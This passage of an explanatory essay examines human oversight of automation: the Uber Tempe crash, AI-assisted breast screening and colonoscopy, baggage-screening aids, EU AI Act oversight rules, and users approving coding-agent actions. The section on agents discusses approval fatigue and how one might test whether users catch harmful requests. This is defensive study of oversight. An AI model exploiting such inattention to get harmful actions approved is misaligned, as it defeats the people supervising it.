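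Other operators used phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked its in-car video and found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using them. The company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report, so 18 is probably an undercount, but we cannot estimate how common phone use was without knowing how many operators Uber checked.

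### What Uber had changed

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The change removed a colleague who could also watch the road and would have noticed the operator watching a television show.

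Uber also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the braking system could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car's automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and was run by the car's maker, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed track.

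When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 mph. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software store an object's earlier positions. Most of these changes made safety depend less on one person noticing a rare failure.

### More cancers with less reading

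Breast screening provides the best evidence that a person and a machine can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

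*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44 percent. Readings fell mainly because about 90 percent of the examinations went to a single radiologist instead of two, which reduced the average from 2 readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

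Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

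The hit rate was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it. The gain did not come from recalling more healthy women, because the false-alarm rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. By the signal detection formulas, d′ was about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without it.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening without it, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 1.2 might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Chance also affects both figures. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

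Studies of AI support in other national programmes support the same conclusion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports about one extra cancer found per 1,000 women with AI support in both Denmark and Germany, without more recalls. These studies are weaker evidence than MASAI because they did not assign women at random.

These results do not refute Bainbridge, because the radiologists were not supervising a machine and waiting for it to fail. The AI changed how many radiologists read each woman's images and drew their attention to certain areas, but at least one radiologist still examined the images and decided whether to recall her.

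### When the machine is wrong

A person and a machine can do better together overall even as the person gets worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median hit rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them.

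Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 cancers. A reader working alone finds 80 percent of those 90 and 71 percent of the other ten, or 79 in all. With the program's help, the same reader finds 90 percent of the marked cancers and 39 percent of the unmarked ones, or 85 in all. The reader finds six more cancers overall but misses three more of those the program missed. A trial like MASAI measures the total, so its good result does not rule out complacency about unmarked images.

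Wrong recommendations can do more damage than missing ones. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

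Both experiments exaggerate the danger in practice. The eye-tracking study included many AI errors by design, and the fake system in the other study was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers. But frequent errors let people learn that a system is unreliable, so rarer errors might be harder to catch.

### Automatic aids for baggage screeners

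An aid is most useful to people who are worse at the task than it is. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) had 30 certified screeners and 31 students search X-ray images for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The aid improved the students' d′ but not the screeners'.

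The screeners followed the aid's advice more often than the students did, although the two groups said they trusted it equally. Part of this difference has a simpler explanation than complacency among the experts. The aid never missed a weapon, so its "no target" message was always correct. An expert who ignored the aid would still agree with that message more often than a novice, because experts are right more often.

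Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that 45 novices searching bags in limited time performed worse overall with an aid that was right 85 percent of the time than with no aid. In every 60 bags, the aid missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms, a d′ of about 2.5. The researchers concluded that even a fairly reliable aid may not help unless it is better than the person using it.

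Neither experiment reproduces the hardest part of monitoring a machine. Half of the bags in each contained a weapon, so participants never had to wait through a long run of harmless bags, and the aid in the first experiment never missed anything. At a real checkpoint, an aid might clear thousands of bags correctly before it missed a weapon. The evidence of a benefit is better for automatic explosive detection, which improved the performance of professional screeners in earlier work cited by Chavaillaz and colleagues. Explosives are often hard to recognise by shape, so the machine gives screeners information they lack.

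### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 55 percent of patients with the software and 40 percent without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The share of patients with an adenoma detected fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the 19 doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

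The study has several weaknesses. After AI was introduced, doctors used it for some colonoscopies, so the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could not adjust for all of them. The two three-month periods could also have differed in season or staffing. Each doctor did an average of only 34 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, too few to show reliably which doctors had declined.

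Even if the fall is real, it may reflect a change in habit rather than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to seeing a box drawn around each growth may search less actively when the boxes are absent, and could recover as soon as they noticed the habit. Skills that had faded, as Bainbridge described, would take longer to restore. An experiment could distinguish the two by measuring how quickly doctors' detection recovers over several months without AI.

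Not all the evidence points to a decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from working with the software. The effect may depend on whether doctors use the software's marks to improve their own searching or as a substitute for it.

A fall of six percentage points also matters less if the software is always available. The trials found gains of roughly 9 to 14 points with it, so patients examined with AI probably still benefit. The loss would affect patients whose hospital lacks the software or whose doctor has to work without it when it fails.

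### Approving what an AI agent does

People who use AI agents increasingly keep this kind of watch. In many products, a coding agent pauses for the user's approval before it deletes a file, installs a program or sends data over the internet. One long task can produce dozens of these requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 percent of these requests. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The figure is consistent with that but does not establish it.

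As with the covert airport tests, a single rate cannot show whether the watcher is missing signals. For example, if five of 1,000 requests would cause harm, a careful user might refuse four of them, along with 66 harmless ones because there is a better way to do the work. A careless user might refuse 70 requests at random, which would usually stop none of the harmful ones. Both users would approve 93 percent of requests. A perfect overseer who refused only the five harmful requests would approve 99.5 percent.

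A company could test whether users catch harmful requests by inserting known harmful ones, with the action disabled, and measuring how many of them users refuse. Threat image projection does this for baggage screeners. Comparing refusals early and late in a session would also show whether there is a decrement. Response time is weaker evidence of attention, because an expert can recognise a safe command at a glance.

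Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may sensibly be saving their attention for when it is needed, but they have also moved from judging each action to watching for failures, a job that Bainbridge thought people did badly. The number of interruptions does not measure how many harmful actions they missed.

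### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, and AI in some medical devices. Most coding agents are not in this category. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop it safely.

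The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training about AI, diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. Those whose model gave some deliberately wrong advice reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not remove this effect, though it may have reduced it, as the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

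The law generally goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, which keeps the second from copying the first.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

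### Keeping the person at work on the cases

The systems that have worked best give people cases to judge, for example by hiding the machine's answer until the person has decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each set of mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists could not copy the AI or relax when it marked nothing, and the combination did better than conventional reading. But this saves no reading time, whereas the MASAI design nearly halved the work by sending most examinations to one radiologist instead of two.

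Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. For colonoscopy, this would mean scheduling some procedures without the software and recording the results. It would preserve doctors' skill and reveal any decline, but they would miss a few growths in the patients they examined without help.

Bainbridge warned that people will stop trusting a system that fails artificially often, so varying a machine's reliability on purpose is risky, even if the flight-simulator result seems to recommend it. Planted test cases avoid this loss of trust if users know about them and the machine's real decisions stay as good as possible. They also provide feedback, which slowed the decrement in some laboratory studies.

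Developers can confine an AI agent's routine work to a copy of the user's files, where a mistake is easy to undo, and have the agent request approval only for actions that would have lasting effects. Fewer requests would leave the user more time to examine each one. Besides the agent's explanation of why an action is safe, the user needs enough information to judge it independently, such as which files it would change and whether they can be recovered.

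All of these designs take time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. So having a person judge every case is worthwhile only where the person adds something the machine lacks and has time to use it. In the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, the car needed to brake automatically.
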